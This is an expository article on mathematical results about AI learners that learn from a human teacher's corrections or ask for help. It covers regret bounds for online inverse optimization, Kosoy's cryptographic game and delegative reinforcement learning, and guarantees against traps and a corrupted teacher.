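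Several results in 2026 then removed the dependence on $T$ without making the regret bound exponential in $d$. The first, Dewasurendra's *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026), proved a bound of order $d$, but its method takes a vote among roughly $T^d$ tests in every round. Cai and colleagues obtained the same rate with about $d^2$ arithmetic operations per round, plus one search for the best option. Their learner also adjusts an estimate after each round, but it takes long steps in directions where it has had few corrections and short steps where it has had many. The regret bound depends on the sum of the squared step lengths. With a single unknown weight, the squared lengths fall like $1/t$ under the usual rule, so their sum grows like $\ln T$, whereas under Cai and colleagues' rule they fall like $1/t^2$ and the sum stays finite.

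No learner can guarantee an expected loss below $\sqrt d$. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each weight is $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, and patient $i$ has two possible treatments that differ only in the sign of attribute $i$. The resident learns nothing about that attribute from earlier patients, so he picks the wrong treatment half the time. Each mistake loses $2/\sqrt d$, so his expected loss after $d$ patients is $\sqrt d$.

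*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, September 2026) matched this rate with a bound of $2^{21}\sqrt d$, or about 21 million for 100 attributes. Each patient adds at most 2 to the regret, so the bound guarantees nothing until the resident has seen about ten million patients. Sakaue also gave no polynomial bound on the running time, and asked whether any polynomial-time method could reach $\sqrt d$.

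A few weeks later, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*. Their learner's regret stays below $13\sqrt d$, which is 130 for 100 attributes, while the constants in Cai and colleagues' proof give about 2,080. Cai and colleagues' learner never lengthens its steps again after shortening them, so it has to shorten them cautiously. Gupta and colleagues' learner shortens its steps much more sharply and undoes a shortening once its estimate has moved far enough from where the shortening happened. Their faster variant needs about $d^2\log T$ operations per round on average, and it is still not known whether a learner can achieve $\sqrt d$ regret with work per round that depends only on $d$.

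Automated systems built on Google's Gemini models found the main proofs in both papers, and the human authors checked them. Gupta and colleagues also link to a version in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

### Regret and mistakes measure different things

A limit on regret also limits the number of large errors. The method of Gupta and colleagues can be run in Amin and colleagues' setting, although neither paper does this. The task reward cancels as it did in the ellipsoid proof, and the learner can ignore any round in which it receives no correction. For rewards between $-1$ and 1, the bound on the total loss from mistakes becomes $12.75\,d$, or 127.5 for $d = 10$. With a tolerance of 0.1, each mistake adds more than 0.1 to this loss, so there are fewer than 1,275 mistakes, close to the ellipsoid algorithm's limit of 1,065. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is 12,750,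 compared with the ellipsoid algorithm's 1,571.

But a limit on mistakes doesn't limit regret. If only losses above 0.1 count as mistakes, a learner that loses 0.09 on each of a million tasks makes no mistakes but loses 90,000 in total.

A learner with finite regret can also keep making mistakes forever, because losses of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2. Sakaue notes that his bound doesn't guarantee a finite number of suboptimal recommendations. Ruling out such a sequence requires that the options can't get arbitrarily close in value. In *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, Kitaoka (2026) considers options described by whole numbers within a fixed range, such as how many units of each product to buy, and assumes that the teacher always has a unique best option. Under some vector of weights, the teacher's choice then beats every other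 option by at least a fixed margin every time. Kitaoka counts every departure from that choice as a mistake, however small the loss, and shows that the total number of mistakes is finite.

### When some of the corrections are wrong

One bad correction can ruin the ellipsoid algorithm, just as one wrong answer ruins the binary search. If the teacher's gap is 0.6 and a careless answer leads the learner to place the gap between $-1$ and 0, the opponent can make the learner lose almost 0.6 per step in task after task.

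The step-by-step methods are more robust because they never rule anything out. In Cai and colleagues' analysis, the attending can choose a treatment that isn't the best, as long as it is at least as good, by her own standards, as the resident's recommendation. Regret is then measured against the treatment she chose. If her choices are sometimes worse than the resident's, by a total of $C$, the regret bound is of order $d + C$, but the learner has to know an upper limit on $C$ beforehand. Gupta and colleagues say their method achieves $\sqrt d + C$ without knowing $C$. They sketch the change to the proof, but the full version is only in the raw output of the system that found it.

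Another way to measure the teacher's errors is to add up how far each of her choices falls short of her best option. Call this total $D$. In Sakaue and colleagues' 2025 bound, her errors add a term of order $\sqrt{D\,d\log T}$ to the regret. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) removes the logarithm and gives a bound of order $GW + \sqrt{GWD}$, where $G$ limits how far apart the options are and $W$ measures the size of the set of possible weights. Both bounds grow only with the square root of $D$, but they compare the learner with the teacher's actual choices. Compared with the best available options, the learner loses a further $D$ because it copies her errors.

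Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, allow the teacher to be wrong in up to $C$ rounds, in whatever way does the most damage. Their result covers sets of options with a particular exchange structure, such as all the ways to choose three items out of ten. If the teacher takes the apple and leaves the pear when she could have swapped one for the other, the learner infers that she values the apple more and records this as an arrow between the two. If the arrows ever form a loop, such as apple above pear, pear above plum and plum above apple, at least one of her choices was wrong, so the learner discards its records and starts again. Each restart requires a new error, so there are at most $C$ restarts, and the regret is of order $(C+1)\,d\log d$. The learner doesn't need to know $C$.

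These results work best for a teacher who makes a limited number of errors in total. If she keeps getting one choice in a hundred wrong, $C$ grows with the number of tasks, and the learner's losses may grow too.

### What the guarantees take for granted

The teacher's reward has to stay the same across tasks and be a weighted sum of features that the learner can compute. If the attending physician also considers how frightened a patient is, which the features leave out, her choices may not fit any set of weights. The learner would then have to treat them as errors.

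The learner also needs to see the whole task, which means every available treatment with all its attributes for the resident, and how the environment works in Amin and colleagues' setting. The teacher has to be nearly optimal, or at least no worse than the learner on most tasks, and she has to be available to respond after the learner has committed itself.

Finally, harm must not carry over from one task to the next. This condition is easy to overlook because the opponent can choose each task in light of earlier ones. It could therefore respond to a bad recommendation by offering only terrible treatments from then on. The regret bound would still hold, because it compares the resident's recommendation with the best treatment still on offer. If his first mistake closed the hospital, he would have no further regret. A limit of 1,065 mistakes is of little use if the first one can do lasting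 harm. If the teacher vets each proposal before anyone carries it out, though, mistakes only take up her time.

### Why one correction reveals the hidden bit

These guarantees may seem to contradict Kosoy's cryptographic game, because the teacher's reward there is also linear in what the learner doesn't know. Let $p$ be the parity of the string that the teacher discloses. Her bonus for disclosing a string with parity $\alpha$ can be written as

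$$\mathbf{1}[p = \alpha] = (1 - p) + \alpha\,(2p - 1),$$

and anyone can compute $p$ once the string is public. The same substitution works in the penalty term $r_3$, and $r_2$ doesn't involve $\alpha$. The reward is therefore a known amount plus $\alpha$ times a known feature. With one unknown weight, a learner should make very few mistakes, yet a polynomial-time learner that watches Kosoy's teacher gets nowhere. Neither Kosoy nor Amin and colleagues compare the two results, so the explanation that follows is a reconstruction, not theirs.

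The learner can see more of the task when it plays than when the teacher plays. When the teacher plays, the learner sees the string she discloses but can't compute the parity of the one she withholds, like a resident who sees which treatment the attending chose but can't read the attributes of the one she rejected. When the learner plays, it picks both strings itself, so it can compute both parities. A correction then compares two options that the learner can fully observe.

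Suppose $\alpha = 1$ in the three-bit example. The learner has picked 101 and 011 and receives $t_1 = t_2 = 100$, so the parities are 1 and 0. It doesn't know $\alpha$ and discloses 011. The teacher objects that she would have disclosed 101. Since 101 has parity 1, the learner can infer that $\alpha = 1$. If she had checked the learner's choice and been satisfied with it, the learner would have gained just as much information.

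Correcting the learner works even in the harsher variant, where the Gamemaster makes the two parities differ whenever the learner is in control. The right choice then depends on $\alpha$ in the first episode, so a teacher who checks the learner's choices reveals $\alpha$ immediately. The learner loses $3/4$ on average in that episode and nothing afterwards, instead of $3/4$ in every episode.

The learner can play the best strategy for $\alpha = 0$ until the teacher objects, then switch to the best strategy for $\alpha = 1$, without understanding why the correction is informative. Since $\alpha$ has only two possible values, the learner can't make a second mistake.

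The teacher does have to correct the learner's own episode. If she started a new episode after its mistake, she would pick her own strings and post them scrambled, and the learner could again only watch. Amin and colleagues had her demonstrate from the state where the learner went wrong so that the demonstration would be relevant. In Kosoy's game, the learner finds out $\alpha$ immediately if she does this and never finds it out otherwise.

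Corrections don't help against some uses of cryptography. In the earlier example, a sign in the house shows a new encrypted number each day. Suppose the teacher now corrects the learner whenever it picks the wrong room. Each correction gives the learner a labelled example of a kind it could already make from the public key, so the learner will still be wrong about half the time, however long she keeps correcting it.

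The ellipsoid bound still holds in this house, but it is useless. The teacher's reward depends on a single feature, whether the original number is odd, and the learner can't compute it. If we instead treat every possible sign as its own state, the learner can compute all the features, but 300-digit signs make $d$ about $10^{300}$.

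## What changes when the learner can hand control to the teacher?

Correcting the learner after it acts is too late if the action springs a trap. If the learner can hand control to the teacher instead, the teacher acts first, in the learner's own situation, and the learner sees what she does. Kosoy raised this possibility at the end of the post that introduced the cryptographic game, noting that her impossibility result no longer holds if the learner and teacher can swap control without the environment detecting it.

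### Switching unseen

The harsher version of the game needs a Gamemaster that can tell who is playing, because otherwise it must use the same rule for both players.

Kosoy sketches a learner that picks one of four modes at random for each episode:

- imitate a teacher whose bit is 0;
- imitate a teacher whose bit is 1;
- yield control to the real teacher;
- play the best strategy given what it knows about $\alpha$ so far.

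She argues that the learner can learn about $\alpha$ by comparing the results of the first three modes. She doesn't work through a case, but one can be built from her game. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the Gamemaster tosses its fair coin in every episode. A learner imitating a teacher with bit 0 discloses a string with parity 0 whenever it has one, which is always, because the two parities either differ or both equal $1 - \alpha = 0$. The disclosed parity is therefore 0 every time in this mode, but only half the time when the real teacher plays. If $\alpha$ were 0, the results would match, because both modes would use the same strategy against the same Gamemaster. The real teacher would disclose parity 0 in 20 episodes out of 20 only about once in a million tries, so the learner soon knows that $\alpha$ isn't 0.

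The Gamemaster gains nothing by changing the odds of its coin. If the parities differ in a fraction $q$ of episodes, the real teacher discloses parity $1-\alpha$ in a fraction $1-q$ of them, while a learner imitating the wrong teacher discloses it in every episode. The two modes look alike only if $q = 0$. But then neither string ever has parity $\alpha$, so nobody can earn the bonus and the learner loses nothing by not knowing $\alpha$.

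The same reasoning works in other games with one unknown bit, as long as the learner can calculate from the public record what an episode was worth under each reward function. Suppose again that $\alpha = 1$. If imitating the wrong teacher earns noticeably less than the real teacher does, the learner can see that the two modes differ, which rules out $\alpha = 0$. Otherwise, the mistake is harmless.

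The learner has to choose the mode at random. The Gamemaster can sometimes work out afterwards who played an episode, since a player who holds a string with parity $\alpha$ and discloses the other one can't be the teacher. If the learner followed a timetable, the Gamemaster could learn it and adjust its rule. If the learner instead makes a fresh random choice in each episode, the Gamemaster can't predict the mode, just as the gambler's coin toss couldn't be predicted in the example with the two slot machines.

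Kosoy considers this much stronger than imitation because in the fourth mode the learner can do better than the teacher. She concedes that no real environment is completely cut off from the learner's random number generator or from the switch that passes control, but an approximation may be good enough. Her example is a Twitter account that either a person or an AI system might be running, where the rest of the world sees only the posts. She thinks some polynomial-time learner is likely to do well in arbitrary environments in this setting, but she leaves the details to future work.

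### Delegating one action at a time

The future work was a 2017 post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. At every step, the learner either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the teacher chooses the action, and the learner sees which one she chose and what happened next. She knows both the environment and her reward function. The learner knows neither, and it never sees a reward. (This makes the setting a special case of the cooperative game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined.)

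Kosoy's definitions let the environment respond to past actions, but not to whether the learner or the teacher took them. Otherwise the environment can be almost anything. It may depend on the whole past, it needn't be a Markov decision process, and it never resets, so it can contain traps.

In such an environment, a learner on its own may lose everything if it experiments, as in the earlier two-room example. If it refuses to try anything unfamiliar, it suffers from what Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia". A teacher who knows which door is safe can show the learner by going through it.

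This works only if the teacher is reliable, and Kosoy measures reliability with a number $\beta$. Let $V(h)$ be the largest expected total reward that anyone could still obtain after history $h$, and $Q(h,a)$ the largest they could obtain by taking action $a$ next. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference $V(h) - Q(h,a)$ is the loss from choosing $a$, assuming perfect play afterwards. Write $\pi(a \mid h)$ for the probability that the teacher takes $a$. She is $\beta$-rational if, in every situation and for every action,

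$$\pi(a \mid h) \le e^{-\beta\,[V(h) - Q(h,a)]}\, \max_{b}\, \pi(b \mid h).$$

She may therefore take an action with loss $\ell$ at most $e^{-\beta\ell}$ times as often as her most frequent action. Her most frequent action must have zero loss, since otherwise its probability would have to be smaller than itself. In a follow-up post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy calls this condition "a rather strong assumption". It still leaves room for error. A perfect teacher satisfies it for every $\beta$. A teacher who chooses as randomly as the poacher in the hunting example also satisfies it, provided that she weighs long-run value sharply enough.

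### Three buttons

Kosoy gives an example in the comments. At each step, somebody presses one of three buttons. The good button gives a reward of 1, and the wasteful button gives 0 for that step and changes nothing else. The third is a trap, and once somebody presses it, every later reward is 0. The learner knows that there is one button of each kind but not which is which, so it starts with six hypotheses.

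The framework discounts a reward $n$ steps away by $e^{-n/t}$, where $t$ is the horizon. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, a reward a million steps away still has a weight of 37%, and the weights add up to about a million. Wasting one step therefore loses about 0.000001 on the scale from 0 to 1, while the trap loses nearly 1.

A teacher with $\beta = 10{,}000$ may press the wasteful button up to $e^{-0.01}$ times as often as the good one, or only about 1% less often. She may press the trap at most $e^{-10{,}000}$ times as often, a fraction with more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point. So she can waste almost half her steps, but she practically never presses the trap. A learner that always delegated to her would get about half the possible reward.

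The learner can do better by delegating for a while, noting which button the teacher presses most, and pressing that one from then on. In Kosoy's analysis, the number of delegations over $t$ steps is at most of order $t^{2/3}$, or roughly 10,000 in a million steps. That is about the number of observations needed to detect a 1% preference, because random noise in a count grows with the square root of the number of observations.

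After 10,000 presses, the good button leads the wasteful one by 50 presses on average, but noise typically shifts that lead by around 100. The good button is therefore ahead only 69% of the time, and raising this to 99% would take more than 200,000 presses. If $\beta$ is 100,000 instead, the teacher prefers the good button by about 10%. It then leads by around 500 after 10,000 presses, and the learner almost never picks the wrong one. The learner loses about half the reward from the delegated steps, or roughly 0.5% of the total.

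### When to ask

The theorem covers any countable set of hypotheses, each specifying an environment, a reward function and the teacher's policy. If the teacher's $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$ under every hypothesis as the horizon gets longer, there is a learner whose expected total reward approaches the best possible one, whichever hypothesis is true. Kosoy also shows that any learner achieves this if it starts by giving every hypothesis some weight and maximises its average reward over them. A lasting loss under one hypothesis would lower that average.

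For a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, she gives an explicit rule. The learner keeps a probability for each hypothesis, starting with equal ones. It updates them with Bayes' rule after every observation and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below $t^{-1/3}$, which is 1% for a horizon of a million. Before each step, it calculates the expected loss of every action, averaged over the hypotheses that remain. If the smallest of these is below

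$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\beta\, t^{1/3}},$$

the learner takes that action. Otherwise it delegates.

If the learner didn't discard very unlikely hypotheses, one with a large loss could keep it delegating long after it could expect to learn much from the answers. But the learner may also discard the true hypothesis. The chance of this, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most $(N-1)\,t^{-1/3}$. For the three buttons, this bound is 5% with a horizon of a million and 0.5% with a horizon of a billion.

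The learner presses one of the three buttons by itself only after it has discarded every hypothesis under which that button is the trap, which it does as soon as it sees the teacher press the button. It must also be confident enough that the button isn't the wasteful one. The confidence it needs depends on $\beta$, as the following figures for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ show.

| $\beta$ | Teacher's share of good presses (at worst) | Chance of the wasteful button that the learner accepts |
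|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50.25% | any |
| 100,000 | 52.5% | below 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 73% | below 1% |

In the top row, $\beta$ is exactly $t^{2/3}$, and the learner stops asking once it has ruled out the trap. It then picks between the other two buttons with hardly any evidence and expects about half the reward, no more than the teacher gets. In the lower rows, $\beta$ is larger and the learner waits for better evidence before it stops asking. It also needs fewer observations, because the teacher's preference is clearer. The theorem's condition ensures that the learner moves down the table as the horizon grows.

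Reaching the bottom row may be easier than it looks. Kosoy points out that if a reward depends only on the latest action and observation, a teacher who weighs the next reward with a fixed sharpness has a $\beta$ that grows in proportion to $t$. But this is plausible only for errors whose full harm appears immediately. A teacher who looks only one reward ahead gives no protection against a trap whose harm comes later.

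### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

The $t^{1/3}$ in the threshold is a compromise between asking too often and asking too rarely. A commenter under the post explained it by replacing the exponent $1/3$ with a general $1/x$, which makes the threshold $1/(\beta\, t^{1/x})$.

When the learner acts by itself, it expects to lose less than the threshold each time, and it does this on up to about $t$ steps that count. Its total loss from acting alone is therefore at most about

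$$t \cdot \frac{1}{\beta\, t^{1/x}} = \frac{t^{\,1-1/x}}{\beta}.$$

Delegating a step also causes some loss, because the teacher makes errors. The teacher takes an action with loss $\ell$ with probability at most $e^{-\beta\ell}$, so that action adds at most $\ell e^{-\beta\ell}$ to the expected loss. This product never exceeds $1/(e\beta)$, because the teacher tends to avoid the most harmful errors. Each delegation therefore adds a loss of order at most $1/\beta$.

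The learner delegates only when no action is good enough on average over the remaining hypotheses. The hypotheses must then disagree about which actions are bad, and so about what the teacher will probably do. Their predictions differ by at least order $t^{-1/x}$ ($\beta$ times the threshold). The information in one observation grows as the square of this difference, just as it takes about $100^2$ tosses to detect a coin that is off by 1 in 100. The learner starts with limited uncertainty ($\ln N$ for $N$ equally likely hypotheses), and each delegation reduces it by at least about $t^{-2/x}$ on average. The learner can therefore delegate at most about $t^{2/x}$ times, with a total loss of order $t^{2/x}/\beta$.

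Raising $x$ makes the learner delegate less, so it loses more by acting alone and less by delegating. The two losses are of the same order when $1 - 1/x = 2/x$, which gives $x = 3$. Both are then of order $t^{2/3}/\beta$, and they vanish only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$.

The constants in the proof are large. For the three buttons, the upper bound on the average loss is about $357\,t^{2/3}/\beta + 5/t^{1/3}$. Even for a teacher with $\beta = t$, this bound doesn't drop below 10% until the horizon reaches about 48 billion steps, although in the table above the learner gets very close to the optimum within a million steps with such a teacher. The theorem describes long-run behavior but is little help in estimating how many steps the learner needs.

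Some readers doubted the result. One argued that a slightly random teacher takes every action with some probability, so she will eventually fall into a trap, and the learner's regret will then grow in proportion to time. That would be true of a single fixed teacher on an ever longer run. Kosoy replied that the theorem compares different horizons, with a more careful teacher for each longer one, and that the probability of falling into a trap shrinks as the horizon grows. This assumes that a person takes more care when more of the future is at stake.

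No action can be infinitely bad here, because the total reward lies between 0 and 1. This answers another reader, who thought the learner would always do better to ask if any untried action might be infinitely bad. A trap is an event whose loss doesn't shrink as the horizon grows, and the learner can risk one as long as the probability keeps shrinking. The learner can't ask forever, either, because relying on a teacher who wastes half her steps would lower its reward. Kosoy adds that the theorem still holds if each delegation has its own penalty, for instance because the teacher's time is valuable.

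### When something corrupts the teacher

A learner that relies on the teacher's behaviour goes wrong if something else takes control of that behaviour. Kosoy's examples are somebody sabotaging the channel between teacher and learner, manipulating the teacher, or taking the teacher's place. Kosoy's framework allows the teacher's choices to be completely arbitrary after this happens, and the theorem still holds under two conditions.

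Corruption must be avoidable, meaning that some policy earns nearly all the possible reward while keeping the teacher uncorrupted for much longer than the horizon, with probability approaching 1. The policy doesn't have to keep her uncorrupted forever, because all rewards after ten horizons make up only $e^{-10}$ of the total, less than 0.005%.

The teacher must also avoid corruption as if the learner would do its worst once she was corrupted. The proof uses this to replace her reward function with a harsher one, which gives the worst achievable total after any corruption. A corrupted teacher's actions then don't affect the total, so the original theorem applies, and the learner comes close to the best possible result under the harsher function. It does at least as well under the true function, because the harsher one never gives a higher total. Since some policy avoids corruption while losing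 almost no reward, the best results under the two functions are nearly the same, so the learner also comes close to the best possible result under the true one.

Suppose the teacher and the learner share a computer, and one command disconnects the teacher's keyboard and lets a stranger type under her name. If she never uses this command, the learner can infer that it is terrible without finding out what it does. But if she occasionally uses it to disconnect the keyboard for cleaning, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

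Kosoy considers the second condition much too strong, because by the time anything corrupts the teacher, the learner may know enough to notice and to carry on without her. A November 2017 follow-up, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, relaxes the condition. Each action has an aversion score, which is higher the less often the teacher takes that action. The scores no longer have to match the true losses individually, but their total over the whole course of events must be at least the total true loss, whatever the learner does.

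This allows for partial corruption. Suppose the horizon is a million steps and, from some early point on, the teacher overlooks a loss of half a step's reward at every step, which adds up to half of the total reward available. The theorem still holds if her earlier aversion to whatever led to that point was stronger by an extra half of the total reward. If the corruption is complete, it is enough that reaching it requires an action she would never take. Her $\beta$ still has to grow faster than $t^{2/3}$.

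Both versions require the teacher to recognise in advance what would corrupt her. That requirement seems reasonable for a cut cable, but less so for gradual persuasion, because each step may look harmless to her.

### When the teacher isn't sure either

The analysis so far has assumed that the teacher knows exactly how the environment works. Kosoy calls this assumption unrealistic but argues that nobody can drop it entirely, because a trap and an essential action may look the same beforehand.

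She therefore proves a second result, in which the teacher has beliefs instead of knowledge. The teacher assigns a probability to each environment and is $\beta$-rational for the resulting average. The learner doesn't know the teacher's beliefs but assumes that they are calibrated, so if it found out that the teacher considered something 90% likely, it would consider it 90% likely too. The learner's expected reward, averaged according to the teacher's beliefs, then approaches the best that anyone could achieve on that average.

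For example, the teacher may be 90% sure that the left-hand door leads to a garden and the right-hand one to a pit, and 10% sure that it is the other way round. The learner delegates, sees her go left, and goes left itself from then on. This is the best possible policy given her beliefs, but it still has a 10% chance of ending in the pit. The guarantee is stronger if the environments she considers possible contain no such undetectable traps, or more exactly, if a learner on its own could learn to do well in each of them. The learner then approaches the best possible reward in each of those environments, not just on average.

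Kosoy sees this as a way for designers to pass on what they know without writing it all into the learner's prior. The learner must still start with hypotheses about what such a teacher might believe and how her behaviour would reflect it.

### What the learner ends up knowing

The theorem guarantees low regret, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will identify the reward function. The learner stops asking once some action is good enough on average over the hypotheses it still considers, even if the rewards in those hypotheses differ greatly.

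In the earlier example of a house with a study and a kitchen, suppose the kitchen's reward is either 1 or 100 higher than the study's. The kitchen is better in both cases, so the learner goes there without asking which is true. If a task in the study later earns a reward of 10 per step, the study is better if the gap is 1 and the kitchen is better if it is 100, so the learner delegates. If the teacher reliably chooses the better room, the learner can then infer the gap from that choice.

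This depends on the true hypothesis being on the list. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, name this as one of two tricky requirements of Bayesian methods for deciding when to ask. The prior must contain the true model of the world or an approximation to it, and updating the probabilities must be feasible. They note that a short list of possible environments satisfies both requirements but is often unrealistic. If the true hypothesis is missing, more observations can make matters worse. For example, if the teacher prefers the wasteful button out of habit and no hypothesis allows for habits, the learner will become increasingly certain that the wasteful button is the good one.

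A learner whose prior includes the true hypothesis may still be slow to find it if its initial probability is low. Kosoy leaves open how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior.

The demand on the teacher's care is severe. A teacher who springs a trap once in 100,000 delegated steps sounds reliable, but over 10,000 delegations the chance of disaster is nearly 10%. If the trap loses everything, her $\beta$ can't be much above 11.5, and $t^{2/3}$ overtakes that number at a horizon of 39 steps. Part of the trouble is that one number has to describe both how well she avoids disasters and how well she tells a good step from a wasted one. A driver may practically never steer off a bridge and still have no idea which lane is faster. (Kosoy's later versions, in which the learner sees the rewards, ask less of the teacher.)

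The environment can react to what the players do, but it also has to be one of those on the list. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives an example of what can happen without such a restriction in assistance games, another name for cooperative games like the one about staples and paperclips. In some of them, the teacher has $M$ actions with which to express more than $M$ possible preferences, and nature can keep choosing the preference that those actions currently convey worst. Any learning algorithm then loses at least $(M-1)/(2M+2)$ per round on average, which is one sixth for two actions. The paper's positive results therefore assume that nature doesn't react to what the teacher or the learner does. Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning allows such reactions, but under each hypothesis the teacher's reward function is fixed from the start, and she expresses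 it by acting rather than by choosing from a small set of signals.

### Computation

The theorem does not prove Kosoy's earlier claim about polynomial-time learners, because it puts no limit on the learner's computing time. To decide whether to delegate, the learner has to know the best achievable reward after every possible action under every hypothesis. If the environment's behavior can depend on the whole past, this can mean comparing an enormous number of plans. For example, with three buttons and a million steps, there are $3^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible sequences of presses.

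A learner with that much computing power wouldn't need to delegate in the cryptographic game, because it could find $\alpha$ by brute force just from watching. The theorem covers traps and ambiguous behaviour, but not the computational obstacle that led Kosoy to suggest switching control.

The closest later results do not remove that obstacle. Kosoy's 2019 theorem comes with an algorithm that runs through a finite list of Markov decision processes, which is feasible when the list and the number of states are small. But all the processes share a known reward function, so the learner has no reward to infer. If we wrote the cryptographic game in this form, the number of states would also grow exponentially with the length of the strings.

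Plaut and colleagues replace the Bayesian calculation with a record of the situations in which the learner has asked the teacher. The learner asks again whenever its present situation is too far from every recorded one in which the teacher took the action it is considering. This assumes what they call local generalisation, that an action the teacher chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar situation as the action she would choose there. They prove that even with this assumption, a learner that asks more and more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments. They obtain a positive result by also requiring that the teacher's policy come from a class that is learnable when no catastrophe is possible.

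A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward in environments with traps. As in Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, the learner never sees a reward. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the learner asks for help on the order of $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ times in $T$ steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 requests in a million steps for $n = 1$, and about 530,000 for $n = 10$.

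The sequel measures the learner against the teacher rather than the best possible policy, so a learner that only matched a teacher who wastes half her steps would meet its standard. Its main theorem bounds the regret and the number of questions, but not the running time. Local generalisation does at least informally exclude the cryptographic examples, because changing one digit of an encrypted number can change the right answer completely. It is one possible answer to Kosoy's request for a natural class of environments without such cases, although it restricts how abruptly the right action can change, not which other agents are present.

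A more recent proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), lets a learner hand control to a teacher at random moments and whenever its own prospects look bad enough. The learner is competitive with the best of several teachers on all but slightly more than $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. But it judges its prospects by the best reward achievable across all the environments it considers possible, and nobody knows a polynomial-time way to calculate this in general.

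Kosoy's four modes seem to work in polynomial time when only one bit is unknown, by the argument at the start of this section. The learner needs only two imitations, one for each value of the bit. With 100 unknown bits, it would need $2^{100}$ imitations.

A cleverer method can't always avoid this, as the house with the encrypted sign shows. Only the teacher can decrypt the number that decides which room she prefers each day. A polynomial-time learner can do as well as she does by delegating to her every day, but delegation teaches it no more than her corrections did. It must therefore either keep delegating forever or be wrong half the time.

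## How good must the teacher be for handing over control to work?

The delegation theorem in the last section requires a teacher whose most frequent action is always the best one. Many competent people would fail this test in harmless ways. For example, someone may work slowly for most of a job but never do anything disastrous. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) shows that such a teacher can be good enough when the environment has finitely many states and the learner can see the rewards.

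### A teacher who only avoids disasters

The setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. In the version that Kosoy published in 2019, a teacher is $\varepsilon$-sane if she meets two conditions in every state:

- She never takes an action that lowers the average reward anyone could still earn in the long run.
- With probability greater than $\varepsilon$, she takes an action that is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon.

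In the three-button example, pressing the wasteful button loses one step's reward, which doesn't change the long-run average. So a teacher who presses the good button 11% of the time and the wasteful one 89% of the time, and never presses the trap, is 0.1-sane.

A learner that always delegated to the teacher would earn 11% of the possible reward. It can do much better by delegating only until she presses the good button, which takes nine steps on average. Once it sees the reward of 1, it presses that button itself from then on. The learner that couldn't see rewards needed a better teacher and up to about 10,000 delegations in a million steps.

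The teacher's contribution here is to show which actions are safe. Unlike in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner already knows the reward function.

If the reward were hidden, a merely sane teacher might reveal nothing about it. Suppose she tosses a coin to choose between two harmless buttons, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 0. Her behavior is sane whichever button she prefers, so the learner can never tell which one that is by watching her.

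### What the theorem guarantees

The learner starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Each one specifies how the environment works and how likely the teacher is to take each action in each state. The learner divides time into intervals of $T$ steps. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis according to the hypotheses' current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis until the interval ends.

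Before each action, the learner checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the teacher some chance of taking that action. If not, it delegates to the teacher. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. As long as the true hypothesis remains, this check keeps the learner out of traps, because the real teacher never takes an action that leads into one. The teacher doesn't have to demonstrate an action in every state, since her actions in one state can rule out hypotheses about the others.

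Write $t = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the horizon and $A$ for the number of actions. Let $\tau$ be roughly the most that a recoverable mistake can cost, in steps' worth of reward, averaged over the hypotheses. Kosoy proves that the learner's average regret over the hypotheses, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most a constant times

$$\eta N + \frac{\tau}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{\eta\, t}} + \frac{T \ln N}{\eta^2\, t}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + A\right).$$

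The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, and the second covers the loss from changing plans every $T$ steps. The third is the loss from following wrong hypotheses before the evidence rules them out. The fourth is the loss from delegating, which is large because the proof counts any interval with a delegation as a total loss. Longer intervals and a lower threshold reduce the first two terms but increase the other two. With $T$ near $t^{1/4}$ and $\eta$ near $t^{-1/4}$, all four shrink at the same rate. For a horizon of a million steps, that gives intervals of about 32 steps and a threshold of about 3%.

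For long enough horizons, the regret under any single hypothesis is then below

$$C\left(\frac{N^6 \ln N\,\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + A\right)(\tau + 1)}{t}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is a constant. A teacher who takes the best action a tenth as often raises this bound by at most 78%, whereas doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples it. The number of delegations grows only as $t^{1/4}$.

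Kosoy doesn't compute $C$. If $C$ were 1, the bound for the three buttons with this teacher would drop below 10% only at a horizon of about 22 billion steps, although the learner needs to delegate only nine times on average.

One step of the proof assumes that all states are reachable, but this requires only a path from the starting state to every other state. A trap can meet this condition because the agent can get into it, even though it can't get out. A commenter under the 2017 post took the assumption to mean that the agent can always get back to any state, and so thought that the result covered only environments where this is true.

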